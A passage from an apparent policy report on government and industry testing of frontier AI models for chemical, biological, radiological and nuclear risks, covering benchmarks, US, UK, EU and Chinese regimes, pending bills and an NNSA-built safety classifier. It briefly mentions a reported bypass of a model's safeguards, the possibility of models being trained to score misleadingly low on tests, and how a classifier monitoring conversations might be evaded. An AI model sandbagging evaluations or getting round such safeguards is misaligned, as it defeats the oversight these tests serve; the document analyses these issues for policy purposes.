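Under the proposal, a model with modest general ability but unusual knowledge of toxic chemicals could fall below the threshold and never be given a CBRN test. Vanschoren was worried about this kind of case. The first stage would probably also need a short chemistry and biology test.

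Vanschoren's main example of a broad safety benchmark, AILuminate, covers 12 hazards, including CBRN. It tests a model's safeguards rather than its knowledge, by measuring how well the model resists prompts designed to elicit dangerous answers. Many models fail on more than 10% of these prompts. Vanschoren calls safety benchmarks immature and says they need common standards. He worked from the third draft of the code, and his conclusions are his own rather than the Commission's.

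Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, measured the gap between benchmarks and the code more directly. They took six well-known benchmarks with 194,955 questions in total and used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to label each question with the capabilities and tendencies from the code that it tested. To check the labels, experts labelled a sample of 597 questions by hand. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

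κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases in which the two sets of labels agree and pₑ is the share expected to agree by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Gemini scored 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies.

Prandi and colleagues found only 17 questions on CBRN capabilities, or about 1 in 11,500. Most of the relevant questions were about hallucination, bias and reliability. They also give a higher figure of 1.7% for CBRN risks, but this includes 3,379 questions in looser categories such as lawlessness and harmful tendencies. They conclude that current public benchmarks are not enough on their own to show compliance with the code.

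That conclusion is sound, but the study is weak evidence of the quality of CBRN testing, because none of the six benchmarks specialised in CBRN. One tested for social bias, another for false statements, and the rest for general knowledge and reasoning. The researchers found in their own survey that OpenAI and Anthropic used tests from SecureBio, but left those tests out of the analysis. WMDP alone has 1,681 questions on biology and chemistry, almost a hundred times as many as Gemini found in the whole collection.

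The agreement scores are also less reassuring for CBRN. If only 17 questions in the collection concern it, a sample of 597 would probably contain none, so the check could hardly show whether Gemini recognises CBRN questions. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that companies use more specialised tests, often confidentially, but argue that the public cannot hold companies to results it never sees. The code's reports only partly solve this problem, because the AI Office sees the full results but the public does not.

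### Judging compliance with an unnamed test

Legislators were right not to name a test in the Act, because a named test could have become obsolete as quickly as WMDP did. Article 55 ties the testing duty to the state of the art, so the duty can change without an amendment.

The Commission can easily prove some breaches, such as a missing report or a refusal to give access, but it is much harder to prove that a company's test was not state of the art. Suppose one company runs a hard virology question set and hires ten experts to red-team its model, while another runs an uplift trial with novices and skips the question set. Each could argue that its approach was the best available, and no official document settles which is right. If a company challenged a fine, the Commission would have to persuade a court with expert evidence.

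A company could also meet the standard but learn little from its tests, because requiring the best current tests does not improve them. When the results are inconclusive, the safety margin matters more than the choice of test, but the code gives the least guidance on how large that margin should be.

The reports could make the standard clearer over time. The AI Office will see full results from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others, including methods they do not publish, and can compare them. If most companies have outside specialists test their filters for several weeks and one allows only two days, the office will have good reason to ask why.

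The AI Office could also publish guidance on which CBRN tests it currently considers adequate, and replace it as models approach the maximum scores on those tests. The experts behind the safety chapter recommended continuing guidance of this general kind. Developers might run only the listed tests, or train their models to score misleadingly low on them. Still, the guidance would provide a definite standard for assessing companies that have not signed the code, and the office could revise it much faster than the EU can amend a law.

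## Government testing of models in the United States, Britain and China

The EU's AI Office can demand access to a model. The American and British governments have tested frontier models for longer, but mostly models that developers agreed to share. China requires approval before a model is launched publicly, but the tests it prescribes have little to do with weapons.

### CAISI and the TRAINS taskforce

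The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), NIST's testing office, began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, renamed it in June 2025. Congress has never formally authorised it, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. A later secretary could therefore probably shrink or close it as easily as Lutnick renamed it.

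CAISI tests commercial models under agreements with their developers. It signed the first two in August 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic, and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*, it had by then renegotiated the first two agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

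The new agreements cover tests before and after release. Developers may also give CAISI model versions with reduced or no safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). CBRN testers need these versions because they can't measure a model's knowledge if it refuses to answer, but developers don't have to provide them.

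NIST's staff specialise in measurement, and few of them know much about weapons. They get help from the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which was formed in November 2024. Its members include defence, energy, homeland security and health agencies, with the Energy Department providing the nuclear expertise. It covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear security as well as cyber attacks.

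The US government has published few results from these tests. The main public results on biology are two joint reports with UK AISI from late 2024, on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on OpenAI's o1. The American testers used tasks from LAB-Bench, which are weak evidence of whether a model could help someone develop a weapon. Neither report covered chemical weapons. CAISI's September 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek mainly covered general performance, security weaknesses and censorship.

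Withholding some details of these tests is justified, since a detailed account of where a model helps with a weapon could guide an attacker. But when details are withheld, outsiders can't tell whether CAISI ran a thorough biological evaluation of a given model or a quick one.

### The executive order of 2 June 2026

In 2026, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, added a second testing channel, run mainly by security agencies. The order gave them 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process and a voluntary framework for developers.

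The benchmarks assess a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which specialises in electronic intelligence and codes, uses them to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask the government for this decision while the model is in development. The developer can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can help choose those partners.

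President Trump had pulled an earlier version on 21 May, reportedly because he feared it would hold American companies back against Chinese competitors. That draft would have asked for up to 90 days' access, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). The signed order forbids using this section to create compulsory licensing or clearance. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* emphasises that developers still decide when to release a model. Arnold & Porter adds that the order does not specify what happens to a company that stays out, which leaves agencies room to create incentives.

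The order does not mention CBRN weapons. A model that could coach a novice through growing a virus but was mediocre at hacking would not be a covered frontier model. General-purpose models tend to improve at many things together, so the strongest ones may qualify anyway, and the order does not prevent agencies from running biology tests during the 30 days. But no agency has instructions to do so, and the order sets no process for deciding whether a model's knowledge of biology or chemistry is dangerous.

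Developers cannot train their models on the questions in a classified benchmark, which gives it an advantage over a public question set like WMDP. Classified benchmarks would also suit biology, but developers would find the results harder to challenge because they could not see the questions.

### The suspension of Anthropic's models

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department resorted to compulsion. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Like the later 5.1 versions, they were one model in two configurations. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence.

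On 12 June, Commerce sent Anthropic a letter that required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Commerce allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

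Commerce often sends private letters of this type, known as "is informed" letters, when it thinks an export might contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) described this practice before the letter became public. It would have been a natural ground for a case about CBRN misuse, but Commerce relied on two others, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies:

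- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which covers exports that might be diverted to military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia.

Both grounds are doubtful. The military-intelligence rule applies to a list of countries, but the letter covered foreign nationals from everywhere. Commerce also had to treat using a model over the internet as an export, though its advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 had taken the opposite view of cloud software. Mayer Brown notes that a bill to give the department power over remote access was still pending in Congress. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that it is hard to say Anthropic "released" the technology to someone who sends a prompt, because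 that person never sees the model's weights or source code. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, but that did not by itself settle whether it had the power to impose them.

No public evidence shows that a CBRN test played any part, and both Anthropic and the administration described the problem as one of hacking. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the letter to a report in which Amazon researchers got past Fable's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities. The administration considered the bypass much more serious than Anthropic did. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* describes a workaround that opened up the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic replied that weaker models, including its competitors', could find the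 same vulnerabilities.

The Executive Brief's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after Commerce directive* relays an Axios report that these safeguards also screened prompts about chemistry and biology. Officials may therefore have worried that the bypass would work on those prompts too. That would still be a concern about the filters, and nobody has pointed to a measurement of how much the model could help someone make a weapon.

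Government testers helped end the suspension. CAISI examined Fable's old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI had tested the old safeguards and published its judgement before 12 June, Commerce would have found the letter either harder or much easier to justify, depending on the findings.

Anthropic also complained that governments have no agreed standard for when a bypass is serious enough to act on. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a standard that scores a bypass on four questions: how much more it lets the user do than existing tools, how many harmful tasks it unlocks, how much effort it takes to turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. The draft covers cyber attacks, and the same questions would make sense for biology, but answering the first would require measuring uplift,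 which takes months.

Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at Commerce under President George W. Bush, wrote on LinkedIn that the episode showed "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking", CyberScoop reported. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could instead publish a control that states the technical parameters it is worried about. Every developer would then know what the control covered, if Commerce could define those parameters.

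### Proposals to make testing compulsory

Anthropic also called for rules that bind all frontier developers equally. By the end of 2026, members of Congress had several versions of such rules, and Anthropic had written its own. The table compares five proposals.

| Proposal | Tester | Risks covered | Trigger | Power to stop a model | Effect on state law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Licensed private verifiers | CBRN and cyber weapons, harmful autonomous acts, loss of control | Developer's size; a suspension needs a finding of imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce Secretary, for 45 or 90 days | Overrides state rules on the same subjects |
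| American AI Security Act | NSA | Cyber threats; chemical, biological and radiological weapons | Release or substantial modification of a covered model | Release generally depends on following NSA recommendations | None reported |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Energy Department | Use as a weapon by adversaries, loss of control, threats to infrastructure and others | Release of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | No release without taking part | No express override |
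| Anthropic's draft | Registered private evaluators | Biological weapons, cyber attacks, loss of control | Imminent risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | Overrides some state laws, including California's |
| Cantwell's framework | Government and third parties | Catastrophic risks, to be set out in NIST standards | Continuous testing of models under those standards | Undecided | None reported |

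Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. The bill borrows the structure of the state laws, with a published framework and an annual compliance audit for large developers. It goes further by having a new under secretary of commerce set minimum requirements for the frameworks. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to retain an independent verifier to judge whether their protections were adequate, whereas an Illinois auditor only checks whether a company kept its own promises.

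The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers all four CBRN classes in its definition of catastrophic risk. The bill refers to weapons assistance "that is not publicly available", whereas California's SB 53 requires the assistance to be "expert-level". A model that gave modest but unpublished help could therefore meet the bill's definition, provided it contributed materially to a disaster.

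Verifiers would need a licence, and applicants would have to submit the benchmarks and methods they plan to use and explain how they will keep them up to date. The under secretary would have to revoke the licence if new technology made those methods obsolete. None of the other proposals deals as directly with question sets going out of date. Panels of experts on particular risks could advise on licences, and a verifier could subcontract specialised work, for instance to a laboratory that runs virology evaluations.

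The standard that verifiers would apply is much harder to use. A developer's protections are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Roughly, this means:

P(benefit) × size of benefit > P(catastrophe) × size of catastrophe

Suppose a hypothetical attack would kill 100,000 people. If a model raises the attack's yearly probability by 1 in 100,000, the expected toll rises by one death a year. If it raises the probability by 1 in 1,000, the toll rises by 100. No existing uplift trial comes close to distinguishing these two cases, so two competent verifiers could look at the same evidence and disagree.

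A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary. The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model with a provisional order lasting up to 45 days or a final order lasting up to 90. Renewing the final order would require a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing at which the secretary must justify the order, and could also go to court. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office gives a maximum penalty of $10 million per violation per day for disobeying an order.

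"Imminent" is hard to apply to biological weapons, because months of laboratory work may separate a model's advice from an attack. The bill's definition, "present or impending", does little to clarify the term. The bill would also make these orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. That might not have prevented the June suspension, since Commerce had cited military intelligence instead.

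Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. The bill would require developers to give the NSA access to a covered model before release, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. MeriTalk reports that the NSA would have 30 days for the review and could extend it by another 30. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model.

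This rule protects companies from indefinite delay, but a model would be approved by default if there were too few testers to review it before the deadline. Even an extended review would be too short for a laboratory trial like Active Site's, so the NSA would have to rely on question sets, red-teaming and earlier trials.

The NSA is a little odd as a choice. It has cleared staff and deep knowledge of cyber attacks, but biology and chemistry are outside its main work, so it would need help from the agencies in TRAINS. The reported list of risks omits nuclear weapons, although the Energy Department has the expertise to test for them.

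*The Hawley-Blumenthal bill.* Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would make the Energy Department, whose national laboratories already hold weapons secrets, responsible for testing. Developers would have to take part in the testing before releasing an advanced model, or be fined at least $1 million a day. The bill covers weapons misuse in broad terms and leaves the department to design the tests.

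Politico reported on 16 October that Anthropic's representatives had been showing lawmakers a draft bill. Under the draft, as described in CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, evaluators would register with Commerce and could accept payment from the developer, as long as it did not depend on the result. They would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk, as under the FRONTIER Act. However, Commerce would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model, and no other federal agency could suspend one at all.

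A company that lost its best products for 18 days because of a letter has an obvious interest in that arrangement, but it is also a reasonable protection against arbitrary use of the power. The list of risks is harder to defend, because biological weapons are the only CBRN class it includes, while Anthropic's own thresholds also cover chemical weapons. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

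Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published six principles on 7 October without legislative text. Under these principles, NIST would write standards for frontier models, government and outside testers would continuously test models against them, and auditors would confirm compliance. An aide quoted in Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) suggested that tests of whether a model can design a biological or nuclear weapon might need national security expertise, while private testers could check whether AI agents deceive their operators. The aide said enforcement was still undecided and could include civil or criminal penalties.

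Other proposals would strengthen the existing office or keep its testing voluntary. Trahan and Obernolte's earlier discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would establish CAISI in law and give it $100 million a year for three years. Cantwell has co-sponsored a bill that would also establish CAISI in law and direct it to develop voluntary testing standards. Senator Mark Warner has proposed a process led by NIST to test and verify models.

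### After the November elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the new majorities at at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. As of 1 December, none of the five proposals had become law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* listed that bill as still in committee in September, and the American AI Security Act went to two committees. Bills that don't pass before the new Congress meets in January expire, and their sponsors have to reintroduce them.

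Trahan was already rewriting her proposal. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal law. California, New York and Illinois could then keep or add stricter rules. The new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

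Most Senate bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster, so the Democrats would need at least four Republicans even if every Democrat voted for a bill. President Trump could then veto it, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. He has dismissed the industry's recent calls for regulation, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes openings for bipartisan legislation but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

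Republicans have shown some interest in AI safety, making up seven of the 26 founding members of a new House caucus on the subject, according to *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026). Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, will enter the House in January and wants independently verified safety standards backed by fines. Whether federal law should override state law could be the hardest issue to settle, because many Republicans and companies want a single national rule, while Democrats have just gained ground in state governments.

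### Britain's institute

UK AISI, part of the British government's technology department, has published more than CAISI on chemistry and biology. In May 2024 it gave five unnamed models over 600 private questions written by experts, and several did about as well as people with PhD-level training. In its trends report of December 2025, it said the best models were well past that level on open-ended questions and gave better advice than PhD-level experts on failed laboratory experiments. Testers had also shown in a laboratory that some protocols written by models were feasible.

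These findings are about the quality of the models' answers, so they do not contradict Active Site's trial, which found no significant benefit for novices on its main measure.

The institute's work on safeguards has had more direct effects. In 2025 its experts sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in the protections against biological misuse in ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, and OpenAI used them to make repairs. OpenAI's cooperation was voluntary. No British statute obliges a developer to give UK AISI a model, wait for its results or fix what it finds, and the institute cannot delay a release.

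### China's filing rules and guidance

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect in August 2023. They require a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion to pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Regulators can keep an unfiled service off the market. The measures exempt research and internal use if the company doesn't offer the service to the Chinese public.

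A national standard in force since November 2025 describes the assessment. The provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The provider also needs a separate set of questions to check that the model refuses what it should. The 31 risks include threats to state power, discrimination, violations of commercial law and invasions of privacy, but weapons of mass destruction are not a separate category.

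The assessment therefore tests what a model says in ordinary use, so a model with excellent knowledge of toxic chemistry could pass if it declined to discuss it. Many Chinese companies also release open-weight models, and the filing rules do little about these once users outside China have downloaded them.

Official guidance covers CBRN weapons more fully. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which China's cybersecurity standards committee published in 2024 and revised in September 2025, warns that extremists or terrorists could use AI to learn how to make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The 2024 version advised developers to keep sensitive data on these subjects out of training. The guidance carries no penalties and prescribes no uplift trial, threshold or capability score. Unlike their American and British counterparts, Chinese regulators could add a CBRN evaluation to the filing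 process without a new law.

### Voluntary access or compulsory review

Speed is the best practical argument for voluntary testing. CAISI brought in three major developers on a single day. Under the FRONTIER Act, the under secretary would have 180 days to write the rules for verifiers. The largest developers would then have up to a year from the first suitable licence to retain a verifier. Even if everything ran on time, the first assessments might start about 18 months after the law passed, and developers would have released several generations of models by then.

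Cooperation also gives testers help that is hard to require by law. After the June suspension, Anthropic promised government testers early access to its models and safeguards, staff to work with them, and computing power for their research. A company that sees its tester as a prosecutor may have its lawyers send only what the law requires.

A developer can stop cooperating with government testers, possibly for reasons unrelated to safety. The Trump administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February 2026, and another company in that position might have ended its testing agreement in response. A developer can also keep to its agreement but give testers the model only two days before launch, or give them only the version with its filters on.

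It is questionable how voluntary the American system is after June. On the day Commerce partly relaxed its controls on Mythos, another developer announced that it was limiting a new release to trusted partners at the government's request, according to Mayer Brown. Companies now know that Commerce can shut down a model overnight on contested legal grounds, which gives them a strong reason to agree to such requests. This threat is a poor substitute for a rule, because nobody knows which test result would prompt the next letter. CAISI is also part of Commerce, which sent the last letter, so a developer that tells CAISI about a weakness may wonder where the information will go.

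Compulsory review would bind reluctant companies as well as willing ones. In New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*, Gottheimer presents it as a way to deploy AI safely rather than stop it. He has also argued that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. He is probably right about clearances, at least for nuclear weapons and the most sensitive biology, but the government may also lack the capacity. The EU's AI Office has faced similar doubts about staffing, and an American agency would compete for the same few specialists with companies that pay far more.

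A law could also require access to models without requiring government approval for their release. It could oblige every large developer to give the government a version without safeguards some weeks before release, but leave the decision to release with the company unless officials went to court. Developers could then no longer withdraw from testing. Neither mandatory access nor mandatory approval would reach an open-weight model from a Chinese company that has no business in the United States, although CAISI can download such a model and test it without permission.

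## Nuclear and radiological risks, where much of the knowledge is secret

Companies and universities can write their own tests for biology and chemistry, but for nuclear weapons they depend heavily on governments, which hold the secrets a realistic test would draw on. In the United States, many of the relevant specialists work for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) and its laboratories. The NNSA is the part of the Energy Department that maintains the country's nuclear weapons and tries to stop others from acquiring their own. Its work with Anthropic is unusually well documented for this field, although most of the results are secret.

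### The NNSA's tests of Claude

Anthropic says its formal partnership with the US National Nuclear Security Administration began in February 2024. That April, the agency's specialists began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet to see whether people could misuse it to develop nuclear weapons, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). They worked in a top-secret environment, where they could ask about classified matters without revealing them to the company. They later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several of its successors.

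In October 2024, President Biden directed the NNSA to develop a way to test models quickly and systematically for nuclear and radiological risks. The plan included automated tests, regular updates, an interface for human red-teamers and computer systems that could handle classified information.

Anthropic says in its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that it runs no nuclear or radiological evaluations of its own and does not publish the NNSA's results. The NNSA gives the company only "high-level metrics and guidance", so Anthropic may learn that a model did badly without learning which answers were dangerous. The same document has about a dozen pages on the methods and results of the biological tests.

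### A classifier built without sharing secrets

After a year of red-teaming, Anthropic and the NNSA began to build a classifier, an AI system that sorts text into categories, as a spam filter does. It had to distinguish questions about weapons development from ordinary ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic describes the process:

1. The NNSA wrote a list of signs that a conversation might concern weapons development, at a classification level that allowed it to share the list.
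2. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier that could label conversations in real time.
3. Using examples from the NNSA, Anthropic generated artificial test prompts, some worrying and some harmless, and ran the classifier on them.
4. The NNSA checked the results against the correct labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier, and they repeated the cycle.

FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number of artificial prompts at more than 300. Because the prompts were artificial, the NNSA did not have to reveal classified information and Anthropic did not have to hand over users' conversations.

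Anthropic announced the results in August 2025. The classifier detected 94.8% of the prompts about weapons and did not flag any harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct.

### From test prompts to real conversations

These three figures reveal roughly how many of the prompts were harmful. If h is the harmful share:

0.948 × h + 1 × (1 − h) = 0.962

h = 0.038 ÷ 0.052 ≈ 0.73

In a set of 300 prompts, about 219 would have been harmful and 81 harmless, and the classifier would have missed about 11 of the harmful ones. The 81 harmless prompts are a small sample for estimating the false-alarm rate. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3.6% of harmless conversations would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 81.

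Because harmful conversations are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can make most flags wrong. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1 in 10,000 conversations on nuclear topics is harmful and that the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the others. In a million conversations, it would catch about 95 of the 100 harmful ones and wrongly flag about 10,000 harmless ones. Fewer than 1 flag in 100 would be correct, so a company that blocked every flagged user would mostly block harmless users such as students and engineers.

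Anthropic at first used the classifier experimentally, to monitor a percentage of Claude's traffic. When events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, it wrongly flagged some users who were only discussing those events. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified their conversations as harmless. The classifier also caught worrying prompts from Anthropic's red-teamers, who did not know it was running.

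Anthropic concludes that the classifier works well on real conversations, but it published no detection or false-alarm rate for them. A detection rate would be hard to calculate because nobody knows how many harmful conversations went unnoticed. The company concedes that its test prompts were clear examples and that real conversations are often ambiguous. A spy would presumably try to sound like an engineering student, and it is hard to tell from the published figures how well the classifier would detect this.

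### Other developers and the dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic offered to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum so that other companies could build similar classifiers with the NNSA. OpenAI's January 2025 agreement with the US national laboratories was mainly meant to let scientists use its models. Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety* reports that about 15,000 scientists would get access, including for work on reducing the risk of nuclear war and securing nuclear materials. OpenAI researchers with security clearances would review selected uses and advise on AI safety. Cleared staff could make joint testing easier, but the announcement did not commit OpenAI to having its models tested for nuclear misuse.

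Anthropic's own partnership became uncertain in February 2026, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology, with a six-month phase-out. The company had refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. An NNSA spokesperson said the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and uses of the company's technology (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*).

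The order may have covered the nuclear tests too, since testing a model involves using it. At least some federal testing continued, because CAISI examined Anthropic's safeguards that June, but neither Anthropic nor the NNSA appears to have announced what happened to the nuclear work.

### Information that is secret from its creation

Government information normally becomes classified only when an official decides to classify it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 makes an exception for "Restricted Data", which includes information on how to design and make nuclear weapons and produce the material for them. This information is secret from the moment someone creates it, even if that person works outside government and has never seen a classified document, and it stays secret until the government declassifies it. Lawyers call this the "born secret" doctrine.

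Zhang and Henderson's *AI “Born Secret”?* applies the doctrine to AI through a 1979 court case. The journalist Howard Morland had used interviews and public sources to write an article about the hydrogen bomb for the magazine *The Progressive*. The government sued to stop publication, arguing that the danger came from connecting ideas that nobody had published together. A judge granted a preliminary injunction. The government dropped the case after others published similar information, so no higher court ruled on the doctrine.

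A private evaluator could end up in Morland's position. A realistic test needs difficult questions and a reliable answer key, and an expert who combined public facts to write them might create Restricted Data. The tested model might also create it in its answers, which the evaluator would then store, and publishing the test would be even riskier.

The Act makes it a crime to communicate or receive Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States, or with reason to believe that someone will use it to do so. A well-meaning evaluator has no such intent, but Zhang and Henderson point out that the judge in the 1979 case seemed to assume "reason to believe" once the government had shown that the information could be harmful. The attorney general can also ask a court to stop a violation before it happens. An evaluator can avoid most of this risk by asking only textbook questions, but such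 a test would have little to do with weapons.

The Act may also limit what developers can release. Zhang and Henderson think that a model that explains how to build a nuclear bomb might well be communicating Restricted Data, even if it worked from public sources. If people could extract such information from an open-weight model, the weights themselves might be "born secret". The Energy Secretary could subpoena the developer, and the attorney general could seek an injunction against the release.

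This is an unusually direct legal limit on a model's knowledge, because most other weapons law depends on materials or hostile intent. But the limit has no clear threshold, and a developer without access to classified information may not know that its model has exceeded it. Zhang and Henderson want the government to set thresholds and give developers guidance on testing. They also want a clear way for smaller developers to get government testing, since they can't rely on informal contacts as the largest companies do.

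They also warn that the Act could override state laws on nuclear information, and give California's SB 1047 as an example. This argument seems weaker against SB 53, which mainly requires developers to publish a safety framework and follow it.

### A test that outsiders cannot check

As a result, the work is divided differently than in biology. Government specialists write the nuclear test, hold the answers and judge the results, while the company supplies the model and builds the filters. An Illinois auditor could confirm that the NNSA had tested a model but could not judge whether the test was any good.

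The Cato Institute (2026) argues that secret government evaluations of AI models do little to reassure people who worry about safety, and that they invite suspicion that a company passed because of its political standing. If the NNSA had declared a Claude model dangerous in March 2026, outsiders could not have told whether the reason was the model's answers or the president's quarrel with its developer.

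The NNSA could reduce this problem without publishing any questions. It could announce which models it had tested, how long the tests took, whether the safeguards were switched off and whether it had asked for changes. Cleared scientists from a laboratory that had not helped write the test could review it. The public would still have to trust the reviewers, but would no longer rely on a single office.

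### Fissile material and radioactive sources

Even with perfect instructions, no one can build a nuclear weapon without highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Less than 1% of natural uranium is the isotope that weapons need, and increasing that share requires an industrial plant. Plutonium is made in reactors, and extracting it from their intensely radioactive spent fuel requires another specialised plant. These facilities are expensive and difficult to hide. States guard the material, and under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, those without nuclear weapons accept international inspections meant to detect any diversion of it to weapons.

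Controls on radioactive sources have to cover hospitals, which use strong sources to treat cancer, and companies, which use them to inspect welds and sterilise equipment. Regulators license the owners and require extra security for the most dangerous sources, but the main international code of conduct is not legally binding, and enforcement varies between countries. A badly run clinic may be much easier to steal from than an enrichment plant.

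The possible harm from a radiological attack is also much smaller than from a nuclear explosion. In 1987, scrap collectors in the Brazilian city of Goiânia broke open a radiotherapy source from an abandoned clinic. Four people died and about 250 were contaminated. A deliberate attack could do more damage than this accident, much of it through panic and the cost of decontamination.

### Few public tests of radiological misuse

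There is very little public evidence on whether AI models help with radiological attacks. The most informative result is probably the radiological uplift that Gupta and colleagues found, though it is based on written plans and a single model. The NNSA's work with Anthropic covers radiological risks too, but the results are secret.

In *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models*, Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) included 50 radiological prompts in a test of ten commercial models, but they measured whether the models gave unsafe answers, not whether those answers would help anyone. Other testers have concentrated on different risks. According to Rozen and Godoy's *Factbox-What we know about US stress tests*, CAISI's stated concerns include cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons.

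Secrecy law explains less of this gap than it does for nuclear weapons. The "born secret" rule mainly concerns weapons design and fissile material, while a radiological device uses commercial radioactive sources. Private researchers can therefore study radiological risks with much less legal risk, as Gupta and colleagues did. Researchers have probably neglected the subject because a pandemic could kill far more people.

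### How much testing these classes need

The case for testing nuclear and radiological risks less than biological ones is that controls on materials already provide most of the protection. Briefly's *Anthropic Has a Plan*, summarizing a WIRED article, notes that the basic science of nuclear weapons is about 80 years old and that North Korea built a bomb without a chatbot's help. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed an atomic bomb on paper from public information to show that the government needed stronger controls on plutonium. Zhang and Henderson themselves wonder whether governments should rely less on restricting information and more on measures that target later steps in making a weapon.

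An example with invented numbers illustrates how strong this argument is for terrorist groups. Suppose a group has a 1 in 100,000 chance of obtaining enough fissile material, and a 20% chance of making a working weapon if it does. Its overall chance of making a weapon is 2 in a million. An AI model that doubled the 20% to 40% would raise the overall chance to only 4 in a million.

But if a government already has an enrichment plant and its chance of obtaining the material is 90%, the same doubling raises its overall chance from 18% to 36%. A model would probably help less than this, because governments can also hire scientists and spend years on the problem. It might still save them time, though, or help them produce the material.

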